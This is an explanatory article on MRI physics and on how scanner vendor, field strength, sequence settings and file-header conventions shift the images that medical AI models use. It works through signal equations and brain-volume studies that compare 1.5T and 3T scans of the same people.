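# How MRI vendor, field strength and sequence settings affect AI models used across hospitals

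## How MRI images are made and how models are tested

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and pulses of radio waves to make cross-sectional images of the body. Doctors use it mainly for soft tissue such as the brain, prostate and heart. AI models use these images to perform tasks such as outlining a tumour or estimating whether a patient has cancer. Hospitals buy scanners from different manufacturers (the vendors, most often Siemens, GE and Philips) with magnets of different strengths, and staff choose the settings for each type of examination. Two scanners can therefore produce visibly different images of the same person, and a model that works well on one kind of image may work poorly on the other. Readers need to know how images are made and how researchers test models to judge how large this effect is and how much of it comes from the scanner rather than from a change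 of patients.

### From the magnet to the image

The MRI signal comes mostly from hydrogen nuclei in water and fat. Each nucleus is a single proton and acts as a very small magnet. *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance physics for clinicians* (Ridgway, 2010) explains that the protons line up with or against the field of the scanner's main magnet, and that the excess pointing along the field is typically only a few per million. This excess produces a net magnetisation, which the scanner measures. A stronger magnet produces a larger excess and so a larger possible signal. Field strength is measured in tesla (T). Typical clinical scanners operate at 1.5T or 3T, according to *Characterization of 3-Dimensional Printing and Casting Materials*, with 7T systems and low-field systems below 0.1T also becoming available.

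Once the net magnetisation tips away from the field, it rotates around the field's direction at a frequency proportional to field strength, 42.6 MHz per tesla, or about 64 MHz at 1.5T and 128 MHz at 3T. A transmitter coil tips the magnetisation with a short radio pulse at that frequency, and the angle it tips through is called the flip angle. As the tipped magnetisation rotates, it produces a small oscillating field that a receiver coil near the body picks up.

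Three gradient coils add information about position to the signal by making the magnetic field slightly stronger at one end of the body than at the other, so that frequency depends on location. One gradient is on during the radio pulse, so only the protons in a thin slice respond. Another comes on briefly afterwards and shifts the protons to different points in their rotation depending on their position (phase encoding). The last is on while the receiver coil records, so frequency indicates position along the remaining direction (frequency encoding). The scanner repeats this cycle many times with a different amount of phase encoding, and each repetition typically fills one line of a table of raw data called k-space. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, then converts the table into an image. The centre of k-space contains most of the information about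 contrast, and the edges contain the fine detail.

In the simplest case, scan time equals the number of lines multiplied by the interval between repetitions. An image with 256 lines and an interval of half a second takes a little over two minutes. Finer detail takes longer to scan, and hospitals differ in how they balance detail against scan time.

### Where the contrast comes from

After each pulse, the magnetisation returns to its starting state through two processes. T1 is the time constant for recovery along the field. After a 90° pulse, the magnetisation along the field regains 63% of its full value in one T1. T2 is the time constant for decay of the rotating part, which drops to 37% of its initial value in one T2 as neighbouring protons disturb one another and fall out of step. Fat has a short T1, while free fluid has a long T1 and a long T2. Tissues also differ in proton density, the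 amount of hydrogen available to give a signal.

The operator controls how strongly each of these properties shows in the image by setting two times. The repetition time (TR) is the interval between successive excitation pulses. A short TR leaves tissues with a long T1 little time to recover, so they appear dark. The echo time (TE) is the interval between the pulse and the peak of the recorded signal. A long TE lets the signal from tissues with a short T2 fade. The values below are from Ridgway and apply to heart imaging with spin echo, a standard technique.

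| Image type | TR | TE | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1-weighted | short, 400–800 ms | short, 6–25 ms | fat bright, still fluid dark |
| T2-weighted | long, 1,500–2,500 ms | long, 60–100 ms | fluid bright, muscle dark |
| Proton density-weighted | long, 1,500–2,500 ms | short, 6–25 ms | most tissues bright, little contrast between them |

These labels describe a tendency. *Recent Advances in Metal–Organic Frameworks for Applications in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* points out that a weighted image never reflects one property alone. The label also doesn't fix the settings. Duenweg, Bobholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of intensity normalization methods in prostate, brain, and breast cancer*, report a TR of 3,370 ms for T2-weighted prostate scans at their hospital, well outside the cardiac range in the table. Two files with the same label may therefore differ in contrast even when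 the scanners are the same make.

A sequence is the full programme of radio pulses and gradients used to make an image. Spin echo sequences include a 180° pulse that cancels signal loss caused by an uneven magnetic field. Gradient echo sequences omit this pulse. They are faster and usually use flip angles well below 90°, but they lose signal where the field is uneven, for example near iron or metal. Manufacturers use different names for the same technique. A spoiled gradient echo is called FLASH on Siemens scanners, T1 FFE on Philips scanners and SPGR on GE scanners.

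FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) is widely used in brain imaging. It begins with a 180° pulse that inverts the magnetisation, which then recovers through zero. The inversion time is the wait between that pulse and the pulse that generates the signal. FLAIR sets the inversion time to end just as the magnetisation of fluid crosses zero, so fluid gives no signal. This darkens the fluid in and around the brain on an otherwise T2-weighted image, so that bright lesions next to it stand out. Cardiac imaging applies the same principle to blood, with inversion times that are typically 400–600 ms, according to Ridgway.

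Diffusion-weighted images use extra gradients that weaken the signal wherever water moves freely. The b-value measures how strong this weighting is. Software can use images taken at two or more b-values to compute the apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC), which measures how freely the water moves.

Cine images are short films of the beating heart. The scanner collects data over several heartbeats, uses the patient's electrocardiogram to sort them, and builds one image for each moment of the cycle. Most examinations at 1.5T use a gradient echo sequence called balanced steady-state free precession, in which blood is uniformly bright. At 3T this sequence is more prone to artefacts, and operators often prefer the spoiled gradient echo. According to Ridgway, slow blood next to the inner wall of the heart looks darker on the spoiled sequence and blurs the boundary, so the balanced sequence yields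 systematically larger chamber volumes and smaller muscle masses. Differences between heart measurements at 1.5T and 3T may therefore be partly due to the change of sequence.

### Brightness without a unit

In computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays, the brightness of each point stands for a physical quantity. ICRPaedia's *Hounsfield unit* gives the definition:

HU = 1000 × (μ_material − μ_water) / μ_water

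where μ is the degree to which the material weakens the X-ray beam in use. Water is 0 and air is −1000 by definition, on every machine.

Ordinary MRI has no standard scale or unit for brightness. *Intensity standardization methods in magnetic resonance imaging of head and neck cancer* calls the brightness values arbitrary because they mix tissue properties with hardware-specific settings. In *Applying MRI Intensity Normalization on Non-Bone Tissues to Facilitate Pseudo-CT Synthesis*, fat had an average value of 297 on 0.35T images and 533 on 1.5T images. *Quick guide on radiology image pre-processing for deep learning applications* shows a similar slice in two patients from the same scanner with completely different values. Even within one image, the coils and the radio field can make one side brighter than the other, a smooth variation known as the bias field.

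Duenweg and colleagues compared the brightness of T2-weighted prostate scans using an equivalence test, which checks whether two averages are close enough to count as the same. Unprocessed brightness failed the test for every pair of hospitals and every pair of manufacturers. Radiologists cope with these differences easily because they compare each tissue with its surroundings. A model receives the brightness values as numbers, and how much it relies on their absolute level depends on its training data and how the images were prepared. In principle, quantitative mapping avoids this problem by measuring a physical value at each point, such as T1 in milliseconds, but few routine examinations include it.

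### What the models do and how researchers score them

Most of the evidence comes from two tasks, segmentation and classification. In segmentation, a model marks which points of the image belong to a structure such as the left ventricle or a tumour. In classification, it assigns a label, such as cancer or no cancer, to a whole image or patient.

The usual measure for segmentation is the Dice score, which compares the model's outline A with a reference outline B:

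Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice score is 0 if the outlines do not overlap and 1 if they are identical. The same positional error lowers the score more for small structures. If a model outlines a cube ten voxels (three-dimensional pixels) wide but places it one voxel to the side, the score is 0.90. For a cube four voxels wide, the same shift gives 0.75. A drop of a few hundredths can therefore reflect a larger positional error for the whole brain than for a small lesion.

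For classification, many studies report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUC depends only on how the scores rank patients, so it would not change if a new scanner lowered every patient's score by the same amount. But a hospital that flags patients above a fixed cut-off would then miss more cancers.

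Both measures need a reference, and references differ in how far they depend on the scanner. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) suggest asking whether the reference would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. A laboratory result from a tissue sample would be the same, but a tumour outline that a radiologist drew by eye would change. A model trained on such outlines learns to imitate the way those radiologists draw. When experts outline images from a new scanner, the reference may change along with the images.

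Developers usually fit a model on a training set, monitor it on a validation set and score it once on a held-out test set. All three often come from the same hospitals. "External validation" is a test of the finished model on patients from a hospital that contributed no training data, and is separate from the validation set used during development.

### Scanner shift and its companions

Scanner shift is a difference in scanner or acquisition settings between the images used to train a model and the images it is later applied to. Castro and colleagues call this acquisition shift and define it as a change in the image that the same anatomy produces. They distinguish it from other changes that often accompany it. The patients may be older or have different anatomy (population shift), the disease may be more or less common (prevalence shift) or look different in the body (manifestation shift),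 and the experts may follow different labeling rules (annotation shift). *RadEdit* (2023), which adopts this scheme, lists manufacturer, hardware, software and imaging protocol as sources of acquisition shift.

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) groups scanners, protocols and patient populations together as causes of "covariate shift", which it defines as a change in the images that leaves the relation between image and label intact. But a change of scanner can alter that relation. If a lesion is obvious at 3T but looks like healthy tissue at 1.5T, then healthy-looking tissue is more likely to be diseased at 1.5T than at 3T.

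Castro and colleagues give the example of a brain tumour model trained on high-resolution 3T research scans, mostly of older patients, and then used by a hospital on a different age group with ordinary 1.5T scanners. Image quality, brain size and the mix of tumour types all differ between the two groups. If the Dice score were lower at the hospital, nobody could tell from the score alone which difference was responsible.

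In *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners*, Hays, Zuo and colleagues (2026) gathered brain images of 996 people from 132 scanners at 64 sites to train software that makes scans from different machines look alike. The scanners came from five manufacturers (GE, Hitachi, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba) and had three field strengths (1.1T, 1.5T and 3T). One site used all five makes and all three strengths. The available sequences also varied. Another site supplied 26 scans each of the T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR types but only one proton density scan. Scanner make was also related to diagnosis in this collection, which matters for anyone training a diagnostic model on such data. All the healthy volunteers came from sites that used only Philips or Siemens scanners, while every site with a GE, Hitachi or Toshiba machine contributed people with multiple sclerosis.

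### What each study design holds fixed

Paired-scan studies image the same volunteer on two or more scanners within a short time. The anatomy barely changes between scans, so any sizeable difference must come from the scanning. In one dataset that Hays and colleagues used, a single healthy man was scanned on 116 scanners. Before any correction, the volumes that one segmentation program measured in nine regions of his brain had a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of roughly 4% to 9%. The true volumes were unknown, so the team scored each outline against the one from his first scan, which measures disagreement between scanners rather than error.

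Two scanners usually differ in several ways, so a paired comparison alone cannot show whether the vendor, magnet, coil or sequence caused a difference in results. Some study designs narrow down the possible causes. The ON-Harmony dataset contains scans of 20 people on six scanners from three vendors, all at 3T, which rules out field strength as an explanation. In another dataset, 14 people travelled between sites and were scanned twice per session under a common protocol. The repeat scans show how much results vary on a single machine, and only variation beyond that level can be attributed to the change of scanner. However, such datasets are small and tend to consist mainly of healthy volunteers.

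*Causality-inspired Single-source Domain Generalization for Medical Image Segmentation* (2021) describes the ideal as imaging the same group of patients under every possible acquisition process, but calls this unrealistic and uses simulation instead. A simulation computes how an image would look with, for example, a different TR or a stronger bias field. The patient, reference outline and all other settings stay the same, so any change in the model's output comes from that one setting. However, a simulation includes only the effects its programmers put in. Researchers can also change one setting on a real scanner and image the same person again, which is more realistic but limits them to the scans a volunteer will tolerate.

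It is far cheaper to use existing scans than to collect new ones. Researchers sort the scans by vendor or field strength, train a model on one group and test it on the other. This method doesn't hold the patients or the labelling constant, and the rest of the equipment often differs too. In the prostate scans used by Duenweg and colleagues, for example, 86 of the 90 patients with Philips scans came from one public dataset, and all 86 were scanned at 1.5T with a receiver coil in the rectum. Another public dataset supplied 170 of the 295 Siemens patients, all scanned at 3T without that coil. Comparing Philips with Siemens in these data therefore also largely means comparing field strengths and hospitals, and statistical adjustment cannot fully separate factors that so rarely occur apart.

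External validation has the same gaps, but it has a more practical purpose, which is to test whether the model works with a particular hospital's patients, scanners and routines. A poor result does not identify the cause, and even a good result can hide a loss from unfamiliar images if the mix of patients is easier.

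## What physics predicts when the scanner changes

For a spin-echo image, one short equation predicts how bright each tissue will be. It also separates the parts of the signal that come from the patient from those that come from the scanner. RIT's *The Basics of MRI*, an online textbook from the Rochester Institute of Technology, gives it in essentially this form:

S = k · PD · (1 − exp(−TR/T1)) · exp(−TE/T2)

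S is the signal from one tissue, and PD is that tissue's proton density. The constant k depends on the sensitivity of the receiving electronics and is the same everywhere in an ideal image. The term in brackets is the share of the magnetisation that recovers between pulses, so it approaches 1 when TR is several times longer than T1. The last term is the share of the signal that remains at the time of the echo. *The Basic Processes*, a chapter of another online textbook, uses TR − TE instead of TR inside the brackets, which changes the tissue ratios below by less than 1%.

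### Grey and white matter at 1.5T and 3T

Changing the field strength affects this equation mainly through T1. *T1, T2 relaxation and magnetization transfer in tissue at 3T* (Stanisz, Odrobina and colleagues, 2005) measured tissue samples at 3T and compared them with values at 1.5T. Their conference abstract on this work, *Quantitative Magnetization Transfer and Relaxation in Tissues at 3T*, reports that T1 was about 22% longer at 3T in white matter and 62% longer in grey matter, while T2 did not change significantly. *MR Acquisition Invariant Representation Learning* (Kouw, Loog and colleagues, 2017) lists a full set of values for both field strengths, with the same 3T figures.

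| Tissue | Proton density | T1/T2 at 1.5T (ms) | T1/T2 at 3T (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White matter | 77 | 884 / 72 | 1,084 / 69 |
| Grey matter | 86 | 1,124 / 95 | 1,820 / 99 |

Take a T1-weighted scan with a TR of 500 ms and a TE of 15 ms. Leaving out k, the equation gives:

- White matter at 1.5T: 77 × 0.432 × 0.812 = 27.0
- Grey matter at 1.5T: 86 × 0.359 × 0.854 = 26.4
- White matter at 3T: 77 × 0.370 × 0.805 = 22.9
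- Grey matter at 3T: 86 × 0.240 × 0.859 = 17.8 (from unrounded factors)

The stronger magnet raises k, but k cancels when the white matter signal is divided by the grey. With the same TR and TE, this ratio is 1.02 at 1.5T and 1.29 at 3T. Nearly all of the difference comes from the middle factor. Grey matter recovers 36% of its magnetisation in half a second at 1.5T but only 24% at 3T, while white matter's recovery falls much less. The next table repeats the calculation for other settings.

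| TR / TE (ms) | White-to-grey ratio at 1.5T | White-to-grey ratio at 3T |
|---|---|---|
| 500 / 15 | 1.02 | 1.29 |
| 500 / 22 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 500 / 30 | 0.97 | 1.21 |
| 2,500 / 80 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

At 1.5T, a TE of 22 ms makes the two tissues equally bright, and at 30 ms grey matter is brighter. All three short-TR settings would probably be labelled "T1-weighted". The T2-weighted scan in the last row depends much less on field strength, because the long TR lets both tissues recover most of their magnetisation and T2 barely changes.

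*The Basic Processes* describes the same crossing points. In brain images they move to a shorter TE as TR increases, which agrees with the equation. At 3T, the equation gives a crossing at a TE of about 73 ms when TR is 500 ms, and about 17 ms when TR is 2,500 ms. Lesions have crossing points too. When researchers began using spin echo in the early 1980s, images with a TE below 60 ms sometimes failed to show multiple sclerosis plaques, tumours or areas of dead tissue that doctors already knew about.

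The ratios depend on the tissue values used to calculate them. Stanisz and colleagues measured grey and white matter from cattle, outside the body, at 37°C. *What are normal relaxation times of tissues at 3 T?* (Bojorquez, Bricq and colleagues, 2017) found published T1 values for white matter at 3T ranging from 699 to 1,735 ms. *Fast whole brain relaxometry with Magnetic Resonance Spin TomogrAphy in Time-domain (MR-STAT)* reports an even lower average of 658 ms in 49 people, with 1,086 ms for grey matter. With that study's T1 and T2 values, the 3T ratio at the first setting drops from 1.29 to 1.16. The 1.5T ratio is just as sensitive. RIT lists grey-matter T1 values from 1,090 to 2,150 ms at that field strength, and a value of 1,400 ms would raise the ratio from 1.02 to 1.22. The equation therefore shows that contrast will change with field strength, but the size of the change in a living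 brain, and in some cases its direction, depends on the measurements used.

### What "TR" means in the image file

Anyone applying such an equation to hospital scans has to take TR from the file header, where manufacturers do not all record the same quantity. In one three-scanner comparison, for example, the protocols for three-dimensional T1-weighted brain images list a TR of 1,900 ms on a 1.5T Siemens Avanto and a 3T Siemens Trio Tim, but 7.07 ms on a 3T Philips Ingenia. The echo times are almost the same, between 2.96 and 3.37 ms.

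Many T1-weighted brain scans use MP-RAGE, a fast gradient echo sequence. The scanner applies an inversion pulse, waits for the inversion time (TI), and then fires a long train of small readout pulses a few milliseconds apart. Two different intervals repeat in this cycle. *Optimizing the Magnetization-Prepared Rapid Gradient-Echo (MP-RAGE) Sequence* defines TR as the time from one inversion pulse to the next and calls the gap between readout pulses the echo spacing. If N is the number of readout pulses, the two are related by:

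TR = TI + N × echo spacing + any delay before the next inversion

Siemens now records the longer interval as TR. *Enhancing studies of the connectome in autism*, which describes a large shared set of brain scans, notes that the GE scanner at one site instead recorded the gap between readout pulses. The set's compilers converted this value to 2,683 ms under the Siemens convention, using the formula without the delay. The Philips value of 7.07 ms also fits the gap between readout pulses, since it is far too short to include an inversion pulse and the wait that follows. For comparison, *Understanding the impact of bilateral brain injury in children* reports an inversion time of 900 ms for a Siemens Trio Tim protocol with a TR of 1,900 ms. The 7.07 ms figure does not show whether the Philips sequence used an inversion pulse.

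Sorting scans by manufacturer doesn't fully solve the problem of inconsistent TR definitions, because Siemens changed its own. *Structural MRI in Frontotemporal Dementia* used two older Siemens Vision scanners and a newer Siemens Avanto, all at 1.5T. The listed TR was 9.7 ms on the Vision and 2,400 ms on the Avanto, and the paper attributes the gap to the new definition. The Vision's inversion time was 300 ms, and a TR shorter than the inversion time cannot be the interval between inversions.

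DICOM, the format in which hospitals store medical images, has more than one definition of repetition time. In one part of the standard, NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2022a* (2022) defines it as the period from the start of one pulse sequence to the start of the next, "essentially identical" one. For the timing data of another type of MRI file, NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2026c* (2026) defines it as the time between two successive excitations of the same volume. In MP-RAGE, the first definition suggests the interval between inversions, while the second could be read as the gap between readout pulses.

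A researcher who sorts an archive by TR could therefore separate scans with almost the same timing, or mistake the difference between 1,900 and 7.07 ms for a huge change in contrast. With the 3T white-matter T1 from the worked example, the recovery term of the spin-echo equation is 83% at 1,900 ms and 0.7% at 7.07 ms. Neither result is valid for MP-RAGE, because the magnetisation starts inverted and the readout pulses disturb its recovery.

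Even with the definitions aligned, sequences listed as equivalent can differ. Siemens Healthineers' *MRI Acronyms* matches MP-RAGE with BRAVO or 3D Fast SPGR on GE scanners and 3D TFE on Philips scanners. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) uses both MP-RAGE and IR-SPGR for its T1-weighted scans. These two sequences fill k-space in a different order and with different timing, so their signal equations are similar under some approximations but not identical (ADNI, 2026).

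### Noise, uneven fields and distortion

T1 and T2 depend on the tissue and the field strength, so the same tissue has the same values on a Siemens scanner and a GE scanner at 3T. Differences between the vendors' images must therefore come from the settings, hardware or software. Several of these effects also grow with field strength.

RIT defines the **signal-to-noise ratio** as the average signal of a tissue divided by the standard deviation of the background noise. In theory, it rises roughly in proportion to field strength, so it is about twice as high at 3T as at 1.5T. Slower T1 recovery reduces this gain. In the worked example, with TR and TE unchanged, the ratio would improve by a factor of about 1.7 in white matter and 1.35 in grey matter. *3D MTR measurement* (2006) found a higher ratio at 3T in practice, though only for magnetisation transfer maps, a specialised type of image.

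Hospitals can use the extra signal at 3T for faster scans or smaller voxels. The signal-to-noise ratio rises with the square root of the number of images averaged, so a 1.5T scanner needs four times the scan time to double it. Shrinking a voxel from 1 mm to 0.8 mm on each side roughly halves its volume and its signal. Two scanners may therefore produce equally noisy images with different amounts of detail.

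Noise also distorts the dark parts of an image. Scanners usually save only the size of the signal, which can't be negative, so noise in air averages to about 1.25 times its standard deviation instead of zero. This effect almost disappears in bright tissue.

At 3T, the transmitted radio field has a wavelength of roughly 25–30 cm inside the body, which is about half the wavelength at 1.5T and similar to the width of the trunk. Waves that reach a point by different paths can reinforce or weaken each other, so the flip angle varies from place to place. Where the field is 20% too weak, a 90° pulse becomes 72°, a 180° pulse becomes 144°, and a spin-echo scan with a long TR loses about 14% of its signal.

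An uneven transmitted field can change contrast as well as brightness. For a gradient echo sequence in which leftover rotating magnetisation does not contribute, RIT gives the equation:

S = k · PD · sin θ · (1 − exp(−TR/T1)) · exp(−TE/T2*) / (1 − cos θ · exp(−TR/T1))

Here θ is the flip angle, and T2* describes signal decay that is faster than T2 decay alone because the main field is uneven. With a TR of 13.8 ms and the 3T tissue values above, and ignoring T2*, the white-to-grey ratio is 1.40 at a flip angle of 20° and 1.36 at 16°. Both ratios could occur in different parts of the same image.

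**Receiver coils.** Modern scanners receive the signal with an array of small coils, each most sensitive to nearby tissue. The number and layout of the coils vary. In the three-scanner comparison, the head coils had eight channels on the Siemens machines and 16 on the Philips. The coils' uneven sensitivity creates a bias field, which multiplies all signal at a given point by nearly the same factor, so software can estimate the field and divide it out. Manufacturers offer their own versions of this correction, which only some sites turn on.

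Dividing an image by a smooth field corrects for receiver coils because it leaves the ratio between neighbouring tissues unchanged, but it cannot correct contrast changes caused by an uneven flip angle. *Volumetric imaging with homogenised excitation and static field at 9.4 T* addressed the two problems separately on a very strong research magnet, using a specially shaped radio pulse for the transmitted field and an extra image with little T1 weighting for the receiver coils.

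**Susceptibility.** Tissue, bone, air and metal become magnetised to different degrees, which bends the main field where they meet, for example near the sinuses or the rectum. Because frequency encodes position, a local frequency error moves the signal to the wrong place:

displacement in pixels = frequency error / bandwidth per pixel

A field error of one part per million changes the frequency by about 64 Hz at 1.5T and 128 Hz at 3T. At a bandwidth of 180 Hz per pixel, this shifts tissue by 0.4 pixels at 1.5T and 0.7 at 3T. Diffusion scans usually collect a whole slice after one excitation, so their effective bandwidth in the phase-encoding direction can be as low as about 20 Hz per pixel. At that bandwidth, the same error would shift tissue by 3 pixels at 1.5T and more than 6 at 3T. Where the shift varies from point to point, the image stretches in some places and compresses in others.

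**Gradient nonlinearity.** The gradients that encode position are close to uniform only near the centre of the scanner. Farther out, the image warps in a pattern that depends on the design of the gradient coils and therefore on the scanner model. Manufacturers know these patterns and can correct most of the warping, but some corrections work only within each slice. In diffusion imaging, the b-value depends on the square of the gradient strength. A gradient 5% weaker than intended reduces the true b-value by about 10%, and software that uses the intended b-value will underestimate the ADC by about the same amount.

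### What the scanner's software adds

The signal goes through several processing steps before it becomes an image, and manufacturers choose many of them. In the typical chain that RIT describes, software may multiply the raw k-space data by a function that fades towards the edges, which suppresses noise but blurs fine detail. If the scanner collected only 192 of 256 lines to save time, the software can fill the missing ones with zeros. The finished image then has the full 256 × 256 grid but less detail than if the scanner had collected all 256 lines.

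The software also multiplies the result by a scale factor so that it fits the range of whole numbers the file can store. This factor has no physical meaning and can differ between manufacturers, software versions and patients.

Newer scanners may also use deep-learning reconstruction. GE, Siemens and Philips all sell neural networks that form images from less data, remove noise or sharpen edges. Unlike an ordinary filter, which treats every image the same way, a network has an effect at each point that depends on the surrounding image. Because these networks are software, an update can change a scanner's images even when the magnet, coils and sequence stay the same.

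### What rescaling can and cannot undo

Most AI pipelines rescale each image before the model receives it. One common method subtracts the image's mean brightness and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a scanner turns every brightness value x into a·x + b, where a is a positive gain and b is an offset. The mean becomes a·mean + b, and the standard deviation becomes a times its old value. After rescaling, a and b cancel:

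(a·x + b − a·mean − b) / (a·SD) = (x − mean) / SD

The effect of a different k or storage factor therefore disappears, but only if the two images contain the same anatomy. If one scan includes more of the neck, or a patient has a large bright lesion, the mean and standard deviation change and healthy brain tissue gets different values.

Changing TE multiplies the brightness of each tissue by a different factor. Raising it from 15 to 30 ms at 3T multiplies white matter by 0.80, grey matter by 0.86, and fluid with a T2 of 2,000 ms, the top of RIT's range, by 0.99, so no single gain can match all three. A gain and an offset together may come close. If the fluid also has a T1 of 4,000 ms and a proton density of 100, a correction that matches fluid and white matter exactly gives grey matter a brightness of 17.7, against a true value of 17.8.

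More flexible methods of intensity standardisation replace the straight line with a curve, which can match every healthy tissue as long as their order from dark to bright is unchanged. A lesion may not follow the same curve. For example, a lesion with a T2 of 150 ms could be exactly as bright as grey matter at a TE of 30 ms but 5% darker at 15 ms. Any curve applied to the 30 ms image gives both the same value, so it cannot restore the contrast between them.

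The 1.5T example is harder to correct because grey and white matter swap order in brightness. White matter is slightly brighter than grey matter at a TE of 15 ms (27.0 against 26.4) and slightly darker at 30 ms (21.9 against 22.5). A correction would have to reverse the order of brightness within this narrow range. But at 30 ms, a voxel containing about 95% grey matter and 5% fluid also has a brightness of about 21.9, so the correction would treat it as white matter.

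At a TE of 22 ms, both tissues have a brightness of 24.5. A remapping gives one output for each input, so it can't separate them. Tissues with nearly equal brightness are almost as hard to separate. Stretching the scale to enlarge the small difference between them also enlarges the noise by the same factor, so the ratio of difference to noise stays the same.

A model may still recognise a structure from its position or outline, although the outline is faint where two tissues are nearly equal in brightness. A second sequence can help more. For example, grey and white matter that look identical at a TR of 500 ms and a TE of 22 ms differ in brightness by more than a quarter at a TR of 2,500 ms and a TE of 80 ms.

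The remaining physical effects need different tools. Resampling puts two images on the same grid but does not restore detail that the scanner never recorded. Software can use a map of the main field to move displaced tissue back, but it cannot recover signal that has decayed or separate signals that landed on the same pixel. Denoising removes some noise but may also remove small structures.

If tissues remain distinguishable on the new scanner, a model's errors there may come from what it learned. Kouw and colleagues tested this with simulated 1.5T and 3T scans based on anatomical models of 20 healthy brains. The simulation left out uneven magnetic fields and voxels containing a mixture of tissues. A linear classifier identified whether a small image patch came from the 1.5T or 3T protocol with an error of about 2%. A neural network trained to recognise tissues from 1.5T patches and one random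 3T patch per tissue mislabelled 67% of the 3T patches, about the same error rate as guessing among three equally common tissues.

Flip angle, TR and TE also differed between the two protocols, so field strength is not the only possible cause. The gradient echo equation can be used to estimate roughly how much each contributed. If T2* is ignored, the white-to-grey ratio rises from 1.09 under the 1.5T protocol to 1.50 under the 3T protocol, and changing only the field strength would raise it to 1.40. The network's error fell to 21% when the training set included 100 patches per tissue from the 3T scan, so the 3T images did contain the information needed to separate most of the tissue.

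## Brain volumes from the same people at 1.5T and 3T

Brain volumetry directly tests these predictions, because researchers can scan the same person at both field strengths and compare the volumes in millilitres. A program segments a T1-weighted image and adds up the voxels in each tissue or structure. Doctors use the totals to look for atrophy, the loss of brain tissue that comes with ageing, Alzheimer's disease and multiple sclerosis.

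Three older packages appear in most of the studies. FreeSurfer compares each voxel's brightness and position with an atlas made from other brains. SPM and FSL sort voxels into grey matter, white matter and fluid, largely by brightness. Newer programs such as FastSurfer and AssemblyNet use neural networks. If a new scanner changes the contrast at the edge of a structure, any of these programs may put the edge in a different place, which changes the measured volume even though the brain is the same.

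### Whole-brain volumes

Heinen, Bouvy and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Automated Methods for Brain Volume Measurements*, scanned ten people with an average age of 64 at both field strengths on the same day. Both scanners were Philips Achieva machines, so differences between the scans can't be due to manufacturer, although the settings also differed slightly. The table gives the average absolute difference in volume between the two scans, as a percentage of the 3T volume.

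| Volume | SPM12 | FreeSurfer | FSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total brain | 4% | under 1% | 1% |
| Grey matter | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| White matter | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Intracranial volume | 2% | 9% | 3% |

Intracranial volume is the space inside the skull. Researchers often divide other volumes by it to adjust for head size, so an error in it also affects the adjusted volumes. FreeSurfer's average estimate was 1,456 mL at 1.5T and 1,355 mL at 3T. A structure with the same measured volume on both scans would therefore look about 7% larger at 3T after the division. The average difference between field strengths is imprecise because the difference varied widely among the ten people (standard deviation 113 mL).

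Heinen and colleagues also compared the programs' results with manual outlines on 3T brain scans from 20 other people. FreeSurfer was less accurate than SPM for total brain volume, even though its results differed less between scanners.

Two larger studies also found small differences in average volume. Goodkin, Prados and colleagues (2020), in *FLAIR-only joint volumetric analysis of brain lesions and atrophy*, used scans of 66 people with a first episode suggestive of multiple sclerosis. Six centres scanned them at both field strengths within a week. With one program, average cortical grey matter volume was 503.4 mL at 1.5T and 501.8 mL at 3T, or 0.3% less. Alelyani, Gameraddin and colleagues (2026), in *The efficacy of multisite MRI scanners for total brain volume measurements*, scanned 38 healthy young adults in Saudi Arabia on a 1.5T GE scanner and a 3T Siemens scanner on the same day.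 Average total brain volume, measured with FreeSurfer, was 0.6% lower at 3T.

The result does not hold for every pair of scanners. *Comparison of structural MRI brain measures between 1.5 and 3 T* (Buchanan, Muñoz Maniega and colleagues, 2021) also compared a 1.5T GE scanner with a 3T Siemens scanner using FreeSurfer, but found tissue volumes about 6–11% higher at 3T. The 91 participants were about 82 years old, an age at which brains shrink, so the average gap of 72 days between scans cannot explain an increase. The scanner models and FreeSurfer version differed from those in the Saudi study, and the 1.5T voxels were 1.3 mm thick instead of 1 mm. Any of these differences, or the participants' age, could explain why the results differ.

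### Deep grey matter

The Saudi study found much larger differences in the small clusters of grey matter beneath the cortex. The nucleus accumbens measured 36.1% larger at 3T than at 1.5T, the putamen 13.1% larger and the amygdala 10.1% larger, while the thalamus measured 6.6% smaller. The hippocampus, which matters most for Alzheimer's disease, measured 1.7% larger.

Small errors at a structure's edge affect both its measured volume and its Dice score most when the structure is small. Each accumbens measured about 0.5 mL at 1.5T. A sphere of that volume has a radius of 4.9 mm, and moving its surface outward by about half a millimetre, or half a voxel, increases its volume by 36%. The same shift adds only about 2.5% to a smooth sphere with the volume of the whole brain.

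The sizes of these differences are more informative than the study's p-values. Alelyani and colleagues describe paired tests, but their p-value of 0.772 for total brain volume matches the result of an unpaired test on the reported averages and standard deviations. An unpaired test doesn't account for the same people having had both scans. A paired test would probably have detected even the 0.6% difference, because the two sets of volumes tracked each other closely.

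*Automated segmentation of cerebral deep gray matter from MRI scans* (Chu, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2017) compared scans of 14 people with multiple sclerosis and 15 healthy controls, each scanned twice at 1.5T and twice at 3T. Participants left the scanner between scans. Measured total deep grey matter volume was higher at 3T than at 1.5T, by 3.9% in patients and 5.9% in controls. Repeat scans on the same machine agreed closely, so repositioning does not explain the difference.

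To find out why, an expert outlined structures by hand on scans of one control and one patient, and the team compared these outlines with the program's. At 1.5T, the program's outline of the caudate stopped short of the true edge with the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. At 3T, it followed the expert's outline more closely. The team concluded that the extra volume most likely came from better contrast between tissue and fluid, and to a lesser extent between grey and white matter. This explanation is plausible for the caudate, but it is based on scans of only two people. It is less plausible for the globus pallidus, which had the largest difference (10.4% in controls) but does not border a ventricle. The sequence may also have affected the contrast, because the 1.5T scanner was a GE machine running a spoiled gradient echo and the 3T scanner was a Siemens machine running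 MP-RAGE.

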